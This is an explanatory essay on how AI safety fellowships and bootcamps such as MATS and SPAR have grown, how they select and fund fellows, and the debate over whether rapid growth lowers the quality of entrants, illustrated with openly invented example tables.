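# Growth of AI safety fellowships and bootcamps, and whether their quality holds

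## What the programs are and how fast they have grown

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including harm from systems that escape human control. Newcomers usually enter the field through a fellowship, a program of a few months in which a beginner (the fellow) does research under an established researcher (the mentor). The largest full-time fellowship is MATS, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. It started in late 2021, was called SERI MATS and then ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, and is now called Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. Shorter courses and bootcamps prepare people for the fellowships. A bootcamp teaches technical skills intensively, usually without an original research project. All of these programs have grown quickly since 2022, and people in the field disagree about whether quality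 has suffered.

Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed about three years of writing on hiring in the field and found that fellowships seem to be the default way for researchers to enter. Part of the reason is that many potential teachers work at AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at small nonprofits, or at the UK government's AI Security Institute, none of which enroll doctoral students the way a university department does. Employers also have little time to train anyone. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded, in Żurek's summary, that the shortage of experienced researchers pushes organizations to hire only people who can contribute without much supervision. Beginners therefore need somewhere to learn to work independently before their first job.

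Mentors get research help and practice in supervising, while somebody else pays. In its retrospective on the winter of 2023–24, MATS said it makes taking on a junior researcher easier by providing funding, housing, offices and research managers, staff who save mentors time by helping fellows plan and finish their projects. MATS wants its fellows to have depth in one specialty, breadth across the field, and research taste, which means the ability to pick promising questions, scope a project and know when to drop it. It trains people to be Iterators, who run experiments within an existing research agenda (a line of work with shared questions and methods); Connectors, who create new agendas; and Amplifiers, who manage and support research.

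### The usual order of steps

Someone with no background usually takes programs in stages, and each stage makes the next easier to get into. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026), a guide for people who want a full-time technical job, starts with two short courses from BlueDot Impact, a five-day one on strategy and a six-day one on technical safety. The courses should be easy to get into, and they give participants an overview of the field and their first contacts in it.

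Technical training comes next. ARENA, a one-month bootcamp, covers the fundamentals of deep learning, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's inner parts produce its behavior. Participants write code throughout. People who do not get a place can work through the same material online, preferably with a study group. Many mentors assume that applicants know this material. ML4Good runs a gentler seven-day bootcamp, and a three-day hackathon from the organization Apart gives people a short first try at research.

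The next step is a longer research project, usually part-time, unpaid and online. SPAR is the default choice because it takes the most people, and AI Safety Camp is the oldest. A small team works under a senior researcher for around three months, and its members can keep their jobs. They hope for a publishable result, ideally a paper at a major machine-learning conference. One project may well not produce that, so *Roadmap* tells readers to expect to do several in a row.

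The most advanced programs are the full-time, paid, in-person fellowships. They include MATS, Pivotal, ERA, the fellowships of GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), Astra (run by the Berkeley research center Constellation), and the Anthropic Fellows Program. OpenAI announced its own in April 2026. *Roadmap* treats these fellowships as effectively research jobs and estimates, from anecdotal evidence, that the median entrant already has a first-author paper at a top conference or something equivalent. They are much harder to get into than fellowships like SPAR. Someone who applied to three to five SPAR projects in fall 2025 had about a one-in-five chance of a place, while an applicant to MATS for summer 2026 had about a one-in-twenty chance.

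Many people skip steps. A machine-learning researcher with several publications can apply straight to MATS or to a job. A physicist who has never trained a model mostly needs engineering training, while a software developer mostly needs research practice. Policy has a separate route, with roughly 15 to 20 fellowships by Żurek's count, and policy employers often expect a government internship too. *Roadmap* estimates that the whole transition on the technical route takes several months if things go well and a year or more in the median case.

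### One fellow's path through MATS

People who applied to MATS in late summer 2026 for the cohort (the group that takes the program together) starting in January 2027 first picked one or more of seven tracks, which are broad areas such as Empirical, Theory, Policy & Governance and Biosecurity. According to the MATS application page, the first stage consisted of some background information, the names of two referees, two written answers of roughly 200 to 600 words, and a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning.

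Applicants to the empirical track next take one or two standardized tests, which cover research taste and technical skill. The coding test takes three to five hours. Those who pass choose which streams to apply to, while applicants to the other tracks go straight to this step. A stream is one mentor, or a team of mentors with a shared agenda, together with the fellows they select. Mentors read the applications to their streams, often interview applicants or set further tests, and rank the people they want to work with. Applicants rank the streams. MATS then matches the two sets of rankings and sends offers in early to mid-November.

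*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's application data, describes summer 2026 as the first cohort with a centralized review and reports about 2,200 applicants and about 120 offers. Before that, each stream screened its own applicants. Some mentors still use their own selection process. Neel Nanda, who leads a large interpretability stream, ran a month of remote training for his prospective fellows in the winter of 2023–24, and a research sprint at the end helped decide who stayed.

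The winter 2027 MATS cohort runs for 12 weeks, from January 19 to April 10. MATS pays each fellow $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. It also gives each fellow a monthly budget for the computing power used in experiments, up to $16,000 in technical streams and up to $8,000 in the others. Fellows normally commit 40 hours a week.

Fellows get their projects in different ways and have different amounts of freedom in them. In the stream led by Anthropic's researchers, mentors pitch projects at an opening session. Fellows spend about a week trying some out, submit their preferences, and start work in the second week with whoever pitched the project as their main mentor. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, most fellows take on several projects, and a typical fellow spends about a quarter of the time on joint work or on learning what colleagues are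 doing. A cybersecurity stream assigns the direction and leaves the tactics to the fellow. One biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude over the topic but warns them, on MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, that he will not debug code.

Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Research managers also meet most fellows weekly to keep projects moving and help when one stalls. Each fellow writes a research plan around the middle of the program and presents the results at a closing symposium for the wider AI safety community. For the August 22, 2025 symposium, MATS used the mid-program plans to choose ten teams to give talks, and every fellow took part in the poster session.

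After the symposium, many fellows stay on for another 6 to 12 months of research in Berkeley, in London or remotely. This extension is funded at $7,680 a month for the winter 2027 cohort. MATS selects fellows for it based on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their milestones. In recent cohorts it accepted about 80 percent of applicants, and MATS (2026) reports that about three quarters of all fellows continue. MATS estimates that roughly 60 percent of the time fellows spend in the program falls in the extension. The usual description of MATS as a three-month fellowship therefore covers less than half of the training it delivers, which matters when judging what the program achieves.

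### Growth in the number of fellows

MATS cohorts nearly doubled in size in two and a half years, growing by close to 30 percent a year. Cohort 5.0, in winter 2023–24, had 63 fellows. The next two had about 80 to 90 each (MATS, 2025), and cohort 8.0, in summer 2025, had 98. Cohort 10.0, in summer 2026, was the largest yet, with 120 fellows (MATS, *Summer 2026*).

The yearly intake has risen faster than that, because MATS now runs more cohorts. Until 2026 it ran one in winter and one in summer. It added a ten-week cohort from September 28 to December 4, 2026, as part of a move to three a year. Its announcement didn't include that cohort's size. If all three took 120 people, the yearly intake would be 360, compared with about 125 at the size and pace of 2023–24. MATS counted 446 fellows since its start when it advertised the summer 2026 cohort, and 631 by the call for winter 2027. Nearly three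 in ten of those 631 joined between the two counts, which were less than a year apart.

For a while, a lack of money limited growth. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS could not take as many fellows as its mentors wanted, so it cut the stipend from $40 an hour to $30. Former fellows had said in a survey that they would have come for less. The savings paid for about 18 more places, more than a quarter of that cohort.

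The terms have since become more generous. Fellows in the 12-week program of summer 2026 received a stipend of $15,000 and $12,000 for compute; for summer 2027 the figures are $19,200 and $24,000. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 when raising money for 2026. At that rate, going from 100 fellows to 120 adds about $816,000 to the cost of a cohort. MATS is raising both its stipends and its number of fellows, so it is clearly not short of money in the way it was in 2023, although it also needs mentors, which money alone does not provide.

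MATS will open applications on December 17, 2026 for a summer 2027 cohort, which will run from June 1 to August 20. In early 2027 it will also start the MATS Residency, which will take up to 30 experienced researchers a year and give them 6 to 24 months to pursue their own agendas. The residency is aimed at people with a serious body of work, including academics who want to move into AI safety from a neighboring field. MATS also plans to grow tenfold again, according to notes to an interview with Kidd on the podcast BlueDot Stories, which give no date.

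Part-time programs can grow even faster, since they need no housing or stipends. SPAR has grown fivefold since Kairos, the nonprofit that runs it, settled on programs that cost little per extra participant. Kairos (2026) expected to accept well over 500 people in its latest round from 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 applications six months earlier. Kairos had three employees in January 2026 and twelve by the time it announced these figures. It now plans to hire research managers for SPAR's newer mentors, which suggests that the lean program had given some of them too little support.

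The company fellowships are small by comparison. Anthropic's took 32 people in the fall of 2025.

### The size of the whole system

Nobody keeps a register of graduates. The best available figure is Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships in 2026. In its retrospective on the winter of 2023–24, MATS put the entire field at about 500 technical researchers. That number may have been too low, and the field has certainly grown since, but the programs now appear to turn out several times as many people in a year as were doing technical AI safety research worldwide less than three years ago.

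The estimate is rough because it is based on research Żurek had not yet published, and her review does not list the programs she counted. Including SPAR would make a large difference to the total. MATS probably had about 300 of the year's graduates, if its autumn cohort was near the usual size, while SPAR, with two rounds a year, could have had several hundred or even a thousand. A total above 2,000 is easy to believe if she counted SPAR, but then a large share of the graduates did a part-time online project alongside a job or a degree. Without SPAR, the remaining full-time programs would have to be considerably bigger than their published cohorts suggest.

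People also commonly do two or three programs on the way to a job, so 2,000 completions in a year could mean noticeably fewer than 2,000 people. Żurek says she had been around the field for four months when she published, and she warns that her review relies heavily on a few organizations that publish a lot, especially MATS. The figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It shows that fellowships graduate people in the thousands each year, but it is too imprecise to support a growth rate.

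Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety, Żurek estimates. Its capacity-building team pays for training. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) lists MATS, BlueDot Impact, Constellation and university groups among the team's grantees. The team's spending is part of Coefficient Giving's larger commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting, training and connecting people in the field). Those commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and are on course to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

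Only part of that money reaches fellowships. The 2026 total includes $160 million for one new research organization, Resolution. But training programs also receive large sums. Kairos alone received $50 million for two years. Because so much of the funding comes from Coefficient Giving, a change in its view of the value of training juniors would affect most of these programs at about the same time.

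People in the field disagree about what should follow from this expansion. Some want to keep growing. Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the field must scale and that the number of working researchers is rising far more slowly than the number of applicants. Others think growth is already lowering quality. A commenter under Kidd's post complained that by the end of a MATS program, half the fellows could not really say why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Still others would change the mix of people before adding more junior researchers. Żurek favors new programs if they draw on more senior people or fill the remaining gaps in hiring, and Kairos, which has itself grown, argues that the scarcest people are now generalists who can run projects and organizations.

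## The case for continued growth

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, and Asya Bergal, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving, make the fullest arguments for growth. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), Kidd encourages more people to found organizations. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (March 2026), Bergal encourages more people to do capacity-building, which means recruiting and training others for AI safety. Both are trying to influence individual career choices, but their reasons also apply to larger fellowships, and Kidd directly answers the worry about quality.

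Kidd and Bergal both have a stake in the matter. Kidd acknowledges an obvious conflict of interest in his post and warns that his claims have less support than he would like. He also lists board or advisory roles at several other training programs and incubators. When he appealed for donations for 2026, he said that Coefficient Giving already funded MATS well. That funding comes from Bergal's team. Two of Coefficient Giving's grants, listed under its former name, Open Philanthropy, gave MATS $2.3 million for a single cohort's research expenses.

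Bergal joined the funder in 2021 and split her time between technical safety grants and capacity-building grants. She then moved to capacity-building full time because she judged it several times more valuable, perhaps ten times. She thinks the gap has probably narrowed since, because the available technical projects look much better now.

### The multiplier argument

Bergal compares spending a little time on direct work, such as research or policy, with spending the same time trying to persuade an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of the friend's life. If the friend agrees, the recruiter almost doubles their own lifetime impact.

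Bergal says the argument depends on how good the recruiter's own direct work would have been and how feasible it is to persuade similarly talented people. Most of her evidence concerns persuasion. She cites a 2023 survey in which 60 percent of respondents named something her team funds among their main career influences, and adds testimonials she chose herself. She offers intuitions about the value of the work a recruiter gives up, and says she has no rigorous method for estimating it. She believes many of the people now joining organizations such as METR, GovAI and Anthropic's safety teams could found a capacity-building organization, or join one early, and would do more good there.

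*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives an example of how much a small staff could expand the field. BlueDot Impact's courses have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full time in AI safety. If the courses deserve a tenth of the credit for each of those careers, BlueDot's staff of seven has produced the equivalent of nearly 100 careers.

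The one-tenth share of credit is an assumption, and it may be too generous. Kidd estimates that the whole field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, so BlueDot's alumni would make up between a quarter and a half of it. When a course is that common, many people may have already decided to join the field before taking it. But even if BlueDot deserves only one percent of the credit, it would still have added about ten careers.

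Bergal also collected supporting remarks from two leaders of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted. Ryan Greenblatt, its chief scientist, agreed that people underrate capacity-building and do too little of it, and said researchers should spend more of their time on it. Buck Shlegeris, its chief executive, described Redwood and MATS as two philosophies for producing more safety research. He found it very unclear which was better and called MATS "at the very least competitive." He thought anyone who had advised against working on MATS in its early days had turned out to be badly wrong.

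Shlegeris was more careful about Bergal's claim on recent hires. He did not know how many of them could build such organizations, but he thought those who could should strongly consider it. He and Greenblatt know MATS's work at first hand and benefit from it, since Greenblatt has mentored for the program and Redwood has hired at least one former fellow. Shlegeris wants more capacity-building at the margin, but neither man says how fast a program can grow before its quality suffers.

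The case for larger cohorts depends heavily on new participants being "equally talented," and a program that doubles in size cannot assume that the next 60 people are as good as the last 60. Recruiters also cannot be sure that the people they recruit will work on safety. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* helped with recruiting workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization, between 2018 and 2020. The most obvious effect the commenter had on any participant was that one of them quit an unrelated job a few months later to do capabilities work (work that makes AI more powerful) at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops did more good than harm. But the multiplier on recruiting is so large because recruiters spend little time with each person, which also means they cannot foresee much of the effect they will have.

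People also need time to train before they do useful work, which is a serious problem for anyone who expects very powerful AI within a few years. Bergal replied in the comments on her post that people often go from first involvement to useful work in under a year. Kairos (2026) now estimates five to nine months for its most promising participants, down from one to three years when it started in 2024. For SPAR, "most promising" means roughly the top tenth. Growth will mostly add people outside that group, and the estimate is weak evidence of how long they will take. A commenter on Bergal's post guessed that half of those who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research.

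Another commenter expected donations connected with Anthropic's wealth to make funding much easier to get, leaving a shortage of good people and projects to fund. If so, programs need to start training those people before the money arrives.

### How fast the field would have to grow

Kidd talks about making the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, though he does not derive that target from an estimate of how much safety work needs doing. To grow tenfold in that time, the field would need to multiply by about 1.33 each year. To grow a hundredfold, it would need to multiply by about 1.78. Kidd puts the growth of deployed research talent, meaning people working as researchers, at 1.25x a year. At that rate, the field would be about six times its present size after eight years. It would take a little over ten years to grow tenfold and more than twenty to grow a hundredfold.

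The field has previously grown at the pace needed for the lower target, tenfold growth. 80,000 Hours estimates that the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI grew by about 3,000 percent between 2017 and 2025, or roughly 1.54x a year, though it started with a few dozen people, and a small field can multiply more easily than a large one. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* uses a narrower count and gives about 1.3x a year for non-technical organizations and their staff, which is close to the pace that tenfold growth requires. Hundredfold growth would require the field to grow faster than it did when it was tiny, and to continue until it employed 200,000 to 400,000 people.

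Kidd's main evidence that something is holding the field back is that applicants are increasing faster than working researchers. The LessWrong version of his post, *AI safety undervalues founders*, says applications from mentors are growing 1.5x a year and applications from fellows are growing faster still. The Effective Altruism Forum version gives different figures, 2.2x for mentors and 1.8x for fellows. Both versions give 1.25x for deployed talent. If applications from fellows grow 1.8x a year, the number of applicants per working researcher would quadruple in about four years.

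The number of training places does not seem to be what limits the field's growth, although Kidd concludes that training programs and founders are the main constraints. If a field of 2,000 to 4,000 people grows by a quarter each year, it adds 500 to 1,000 jobs. Żurek's lower estimate for 2026 was 2,000 fellowship graduates. Some of those fellows will do two programs or return to a degree, and some jobs open because people leave. Even so, there seem to be at least two graduates for every job that growth creates.

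In a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd himself placed the difficulty later, at hiring. He said employers tell MATS that they have the money and the need to hire, but that applicants fall short of their standard. Once an organization has grown quickly, he said, it has to ask whether each new person is good enough to justify the extra management. He believed that one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 direct reports. He said MATS exists to bring people up to the employers' standard. That is a good reason to have programs like MATS, but it supports longer or better training at least as well as it supports more places.

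Kidd (2023) argued in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* that the field needs many small teams working side by side. There may be too little time for a few teams to do everything in sequence, and different approaches are less likely to fail for the same reason. Such teams lack research leads, people who can direct a project and explain how it would reduce the danger from AI. Engineers are easier to train, because bootcamps can use ordinary machine-learning tutors. Kidd thought that good mentors and a group of peers were the best way to develop leads. On this view, growth in fellowships is useful to the extent that they produce people who can lead others.

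### Kidd's replies to the fear of dilution

In May 2023, MATS called the fear that the field was growing too fast real and important. It pointed to barriers that kept out people with the wrong motives: stipends well below industry internship pay, an application that required serious thought about AI safety, and a requirement that fellows already know the basics. By November 2025, Kidd was writing that he did not really understand the worry about dilution, and he gave three replies to it.

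Kidd argued that later stages can keep their standards high however many people come in at the start. If outreach attracts many weak candidates, grantmakers and selective programs such as ARENA and MATS can turn them away. Forums can moderate posts more strictly, and funders can cut funding as a last resort. MATS has had room to be selective, accepting 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025. Kidd's argument is weaker when MATS itself is growing, because MATS is one of the filters he relies on. If its standard slipped, employers would have to do the filtering, and they have the least time for it. Critics also doubt that any filter stays accurate when thousands of people are trying to get through it.

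Kidd also argues that most smart people do not work on AI safety, and that until recently academics had trouble recognizing it as a serious subject. Newcomers could therefore be better than the people already in the field. He has said that many of the applicants MATS rejected, when it accepted about 15 percent, were very proficient researchers or engineers. Most able people are certainly outside a field this small, but a program needs to know whether they apply and whether it can identify them.

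According to Kairos, when applications to SPAR surged in 2026, the number of weak applications rose faster than the number of strong ones. The average applicant was therefore worse, but the program still had more good people to choose from, as Kidd would predict. With careful selection, SPAR could have filled the same number of places with better people. However, Kairos also added places, and its figures do not show how the quality of the average participant changed.

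Finally, Kidd expects a larger field to achieve more in total even if the average researcher is weaker.

### When a lower average gives a larger total

This last reply depends on what else changes when a program doubles, which some invented numbers can illustrate. A cohort of 60 fellows produces 10 units of useful research each. The program then adds 60 weaker fellows, who produce 6 units each if they get the same mentoring.

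| Case | First 60 fellows | Added 60 fellows | Cost to other researchers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before doubling | 600 | none | 0 | 600 |
| Mentoring keeps pace | 600 | 360 | 0 | 960 |
| Each fellow gets half the mentoring and produces half as much | 300 | 180 | 0 | 480 |
| Mentoring keeps pace, but each added fellow costs others 7 units | 600 | 360 | 420 | 540 |

If mentoring keeps pace, Kidd is right. Average output per fellow falls from 10 units to 8, while the total rises by 60 percent. The total would rise even if the added fellows produced only 1 unit each, as long as they didn't reduce anyone else's output. The added fellows would still have to be worth the money. At $40,800 each, their research costs $6,800 a unit, compared with $4,080 if they were as productive as the first 60.

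If the program doubles its fellows without adding mentors, it can produce less research than before. In this example, doubling increases total research only if halving the mentoring reduces each fellow's output by less than 37.5 percent. MATS can probably avoid the worst of this loss because it accepted only 27 percent of mentor applicants for winter 2026 and could take more, though the extra mentors would have to be about as good as the current ones.

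The last case is the hardest to detect. Weak researchers can take time from others, who have to review poor papers, follow up misleading results or read another hundred job applications. In a field of 2,000 people who each produce 10 units over the same period, a loss of 420 units is about 2 percent of total output. Few people would notice a 2 percent loss in their own work, but the total would more than cancel what the added fellows contributed.

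Averages can also mislead if a few people do most of the valuable work, and 80,000 Hours and Kairos both think talent in the field is distributed that way. Doubling a cohort might then be worthwhile for the chance of finding one more exceptional researcher, even if the other 59 added little. This argument is strongest when selection is poor, because a program that could reliably spot exceptional people would already have admitted them to the smaller cohort. Kidd's reply about high standards depends on good selection, so the two arguments weaken each other, though he can still use both.

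### The comparison with AI companies

Kidd also compares the field with the leading AI companies. An influential 2022 memo warned against building a mass movement around AI safety because it would dilute the field's quality. The companies then grew two- to threefold a year, which Kidd describes as "apparently unconcerned by dilution." If they double their staff each year while safety research grows 1.25x, the number of company employees per safety researcher quadruples in about three years. Some safety teams have grown as fast as the companies. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and that FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, was doubling.

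He said MATS had also doubled every year over its history. Measured by cohort size, that is about right only if one counts from the pilot, when around five people did the research phase. Recent cohorts have grown far more slowly.

The companies' growth is weak evidence that dilution is harmless. A company that hires badly will eventually lose customers or fall behind a rival. Another commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* pointed out that safety nonprofits lack this market feedback. Their feedback comes mainly from funders, the AI companies and what is prestigious in the San Francisco Bay Area. A safety program could get worse for years without this feedback revealing it.

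Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and made the complaint about half of MATS's fellows, rejected the comparison in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. He thought the companies' growth had been bad for the world and that it made little sense to see safety as a race against them. He questioned whether safety would have progressed any differently without the most scalable kinds of applied safety work. As evidence that it would not, he said that Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about as well aligned as Anthropic's latest models. If size were the aim, he added, people could join Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which could absorb any amount of talent.

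Kidd answered that he did not think the companies' growth was good either, but that it was bad for safety talent to fall behind. He had in mind a race to lower the "alignment tax," the extra burden of making an AI system safe, as far as possible at every stage of AI development. A company is more likely to take a precaution that adds little burden.

This is a better argument than the comparison of growth rates, and it does not require the number of safety researchers to grow as fast as the number of company employees. Once someone finds a cheap way to make models safer, every company can use it, however many people it employs. Other safety work does grow with the industry, because each new model needs testing and each new use needs monitoring. The case for growth is strongest for this second kind of work, where another competent person is useful even if they will never start a research agenda.

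## The case that growth lowers quality

People worried about dilution before most of the large programs existed. After the 2022 memo against "mass movement building," enough people criticized training programs for growing too fast that MATS published *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* on May 4, 2023. It responded to three complaints: that programs train more researchers than there are jobs for, that some recruits end up doing capabilities work, and that naive or overly deferential newcomers weaken the field's reasoning.

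On jobs, MATS replied that former fellows had already started three teams or organizations that could hire others, including Apollo Research, and that it expected more employers and funders to appear. On reasoning, it told fellows to "download but don't defer," meaning they should learn how their mentor thinks without taking the conclusions on trust. A month into the in-person phase, every fellow had to submit a plan naming the danger they were working on and explaining how their project would reduce it. MATS also invited seminar speakers who disagreed with one another and mixed fellows from different streams in housing and discussion groups.

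People who wanted to start new programs found the objections hard to act on. *A proposed approach for AI safety movement building projects* argued that critics seldom specified what they objected to or what an acceptable project would look like. Because organizers could not weigh the risks, some did nothing.

Critics commenting on *AI safety undervalues founders* in November 2025 were more specific. Oliver Habryka made the most forceful case, and other commenters added to it. He thinks the median MATS fellow has become weaker over several cohorts. He wants many more people to found new organizations, but he objects to the idea that a field can grow quickly and rely on filters to protect its quality.

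### Applicants who learn to look suitable

Kidd had argued that selective programs can keep their standards high however many people apply. Habryka answered that some of the people these programs reject stay around, think the field owes them a place, and start working against the people who judge them. He said this makes almost every way of evaluating talent less informative, and that in the worst case organized groups try to make the field's judgment worse so that they can get in. He compared this with elite universities, where many people who would not have been admitted in earlier decades now press for easier admission and higher grades. He thought the danger was greatest with people whose identity is built around belonging to the group.

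Applicants also have more to gain than they used to. Habryka pointed out that machine-learning jobs in industry are now among the most prestigious and best paid in the world, and MATS is a way into them. The stipend matters less, since the latest increase only returns it to the $40 an hour MATS paid before cutting it in 2023–24.

Habryka said the economics of the "market for lemons" applies directly to program applications. The economist George Akerlof described the problem in 1970, using second-hand cars. Suppose half the cars for sale are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are lemons worth $4,000. Sellers know which kind they have but buyers can't tell, so buyers offer the average, $7,000. If owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they keep their cars. Only lemons are then left for sale, and the price falls to $4,000.

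In a fellowship, the applicants are the sellers. If employers cannot tell strong graduates from weak ones, they will treat every graduate as average. The strongest candidates have other good options, so they may decide the program isn't worth their time, which lowers the average again. So far there is little sign of strong candidates staying away, since SPAR's surge in applications in 2026 also brought more strong applicants.

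The commenter who had helped with recruiting workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested that the people a recruiter can persuade fastest may tend to be those most easily confused about strategy. If so, a program that measures its success by how many people it persuades will favor the wrong people.

Selection can get worse even if no strong candidate withdraws. In an invented example, a program has 120 places and a test that passes 80 percent of suitable applicants and 5 percent of unsuitable ones. The program fills its places at random from those who pass.

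| Case | Suitable applicants who pass | Unsuitable applicants who pass | Suitable fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 applicants, 100 of them suitable | 80 | 45 | 77 of 120 |
| 4,000 applicants, 200 of them suitable | 160 | 190 | 55 of 120 |
| The same 4,000, but 15 percent of the unsuitable now pass | 160 | 570 | 26 of 120 |
| The same 4,000 with a stricter test, which passes 40 percent of the suitable and 1 percent of the unsuitable | 80 | 38 | 80 of 118 |

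Between the first case and the second, the number of suitable applicants doubles and the test stays the same, but the cohort gets worse. The program also looks more selective, because its acceptance rate falls from 12 percent to 3 percent. For this reason, Habryka was unimpressed when Kidd cited MATS's falling acceptance rate. He said his argument assumed heavier competition for places, so only a rising rate would have counted against it. Kidd said he had not meant the figure as counter-evidence on its own.

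Kidd's remedy, a higher standard, corresponds to the last case. It works as long as the stricter test can still tell the two groups apart, but the program would reject 120 of the 200 suitable applicants. Another commenter also argued that a harsher filter overlooks more good candidates, and that selection takes money and skilled people's time. At 20 minutes each, reading the roughly 2,200 applications MATS received for summer 2026 would take more than 730 hours, or about 18 working weeks.

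Kidd conceded that he might be naive about how easily programs can adjust their standards. But he had done a lot of selecting at MATS, the London office LISA and the funding platform Manifund, and had not felt much pressure from rejected applicants to lower the bar. He said the pressure might come later, or might only show up across the whole field. He thought the universities' problem was undesirable but not fatal, and that AI safety seemed far from it. A commenter who also builds training programs noted that investment banks, consultancies and trading firms attract many ambitious applicants and still seem to do fine, but added that AI safety has worse feedback, which makes it harder to tell whether someone is working on what matters.

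Habryka's argument applies more to motives than to skills, because professing concern about AI risk is easier than faking a coding test of three to five hours. One commenter thought AI companies find selection easier because they need to care less about motives. Kidd replied that Anthropic, at least, prefers people who share its mission, especially on its safety teams, and has trouble finding them. A former fellow from cohorts 4.0 and 8.0 suggested that MATS state on its website that AI could kill everyone, to deter people who only want a line on their résumé. They also proposed testing applicants on the basic arguments about AI risk, without internet access. The website message might deter some people, but applicants would soon learn the answers to the test.

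How much this matters depends on whether fellows need the right motives. Habryka softened his position on this, explaining that he had been thinking of people he would hire at Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong. He said he felt much less strongly that the field as a whole needs people who care about extinction risk. If a skilled researcher with other motives can do equally useful work, programs lose less by misjudging fellows' motives.

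Programs could check for this kind of decline by tracking how well admission scores predict fellows' later success. The predictions should get worse if applicants are learning to pass the tests. MATS could make this comparison for each cohort, as long as its measure of later success doesn't reward the same polish as the admission tests. Rising scores alone would prove little, because they could come from better fellows or from applicants who are better prepared for the tests.

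### Newcomers who arrive faster than they can learn

A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* thought AI safety could grow too fast for newcomers to absorb the field's knowledge and its thinking about strategy, and pass these on to the next arrivals. The commenter compared this to the Eternal September of Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups. Every September, new students got university accounts and posted without knowing the customs, and the regulars taught them. From late 1993, commercial internet providers began bringing in new users all year round, more than the regulars could teach.

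The faster a field grows, the larger its share of newcomers. If it grows by a factor *g* each year and nobody leaves, the share who joined within the past two years is 1 − 1/*g*². At 1.25x a year, Kidd's figure for working researchers, that share is 36 percent. It is 44 percent at the pace needed for tenfold growth in eight years, and 68 percent at the pace needed for hundredfold growth in the same period. If people need two years in the field before they can teach its reasoning to others, there are almost two potential teachers for each newcomer at the present rate, but there would be fewer than one for every two newcomers at the fastest rate.

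The field therefore still seems able to teach its new members, but the training programs are under more strain. If they graduate 2,000 people a year into a field of 2,000 to 4,000 workers, there is one new graduate for every one or two people already working. Fellows also learn much from each other. MATS considered this an advantage in 2023, because fellows who spend far more time with their peers than with their mentors are more likely to question a mentor's assumptions. But they can only do so if some of them already know the arguments, so more time with peers will not help much in a cohort where few do.

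The commenter who raised the Eternal September also worried that many weak recruits joining a university or city group could hold back the good ones before they reach a selective program, because people need able peers to develop. MATS could then receive worse applicants even if it kept its own standard. The commenter also suspected that a few researchers do most of the valuable work, and that a high concentration of talent attracts them more than a large field does. Supporters of larger cohorts share this belief about exceptional researchers but see it as a reason to expand.

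Kidd proposed stricter moderation to protect crowded forums, which would remove poor posts without teaching anyone. Kidd said MATS had also run workshops and reading groups on AI safety strategy many times, but fellows were less interested in them than in its seminars. One commenter suspected that fellows were too busy competing for extension funding. Kidd answered that most fellows now get an extension, so the pressure might not be that great.

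He also questioned whether fellows need much strategy so early. They probably spend more time on experiments and less on strategy documents than fellows did three years ago, which he thinks is good. He said most of the technical mentors Habryka rates highly seem to believe that people can learn strategy and research taste on the job. Habryka agreed that they often can. But someone at the new job has to teach them, and a manager with 18 direct reports, like the one Kidd described at Anthropic, will not have much time for it.

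### The first enthusiasts have already applied

Later cohorts could also know less about AI safety even if nobody games the tests and the teaching is sound. Another commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* guessed that the first MATS cohorts drew on people who had long been interested in the subject and wanted something like a summer internship. Those people applied early, so as MATS ran more and larger cohorts, it had to fill a growing share of its places with people who had discovered the field recently.

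Suppose 300 people with a long-standing interest in AI safety exist when a program begins, and 40 more appear each year. If the program takes 120 people a year and always prefers this group, it uses up the backlog in just under four years. After that, the group can make up at most a third of its fellows. If the program then expands to 360 places a year, that share falls to at most a ninth, because it was already taking everyone in the group.

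MATS expected its average applicant to be somewhat weaker when it first advertised more widely. It had mainly advertised by word of mouth, in AI safety chat groups and forums, and on specialist job boards. For summer 2023 it added a Twitter post and a mention on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. At the time of writing, MATS had not seen a large influx of applicants from those channels.

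In line with this account, Kidd has noticed that the fraction of fellows strongly disposed to be Connectors, the people who create new agendas, seems to have fallen, though their total number has generally risen. He attributes the wider change in MATS to a shift from theoretical mentors to empirical ones. Since mentors choose their own fellows, that shift could produce the same pattern even if plenty of longtime enthusiasts were still available.

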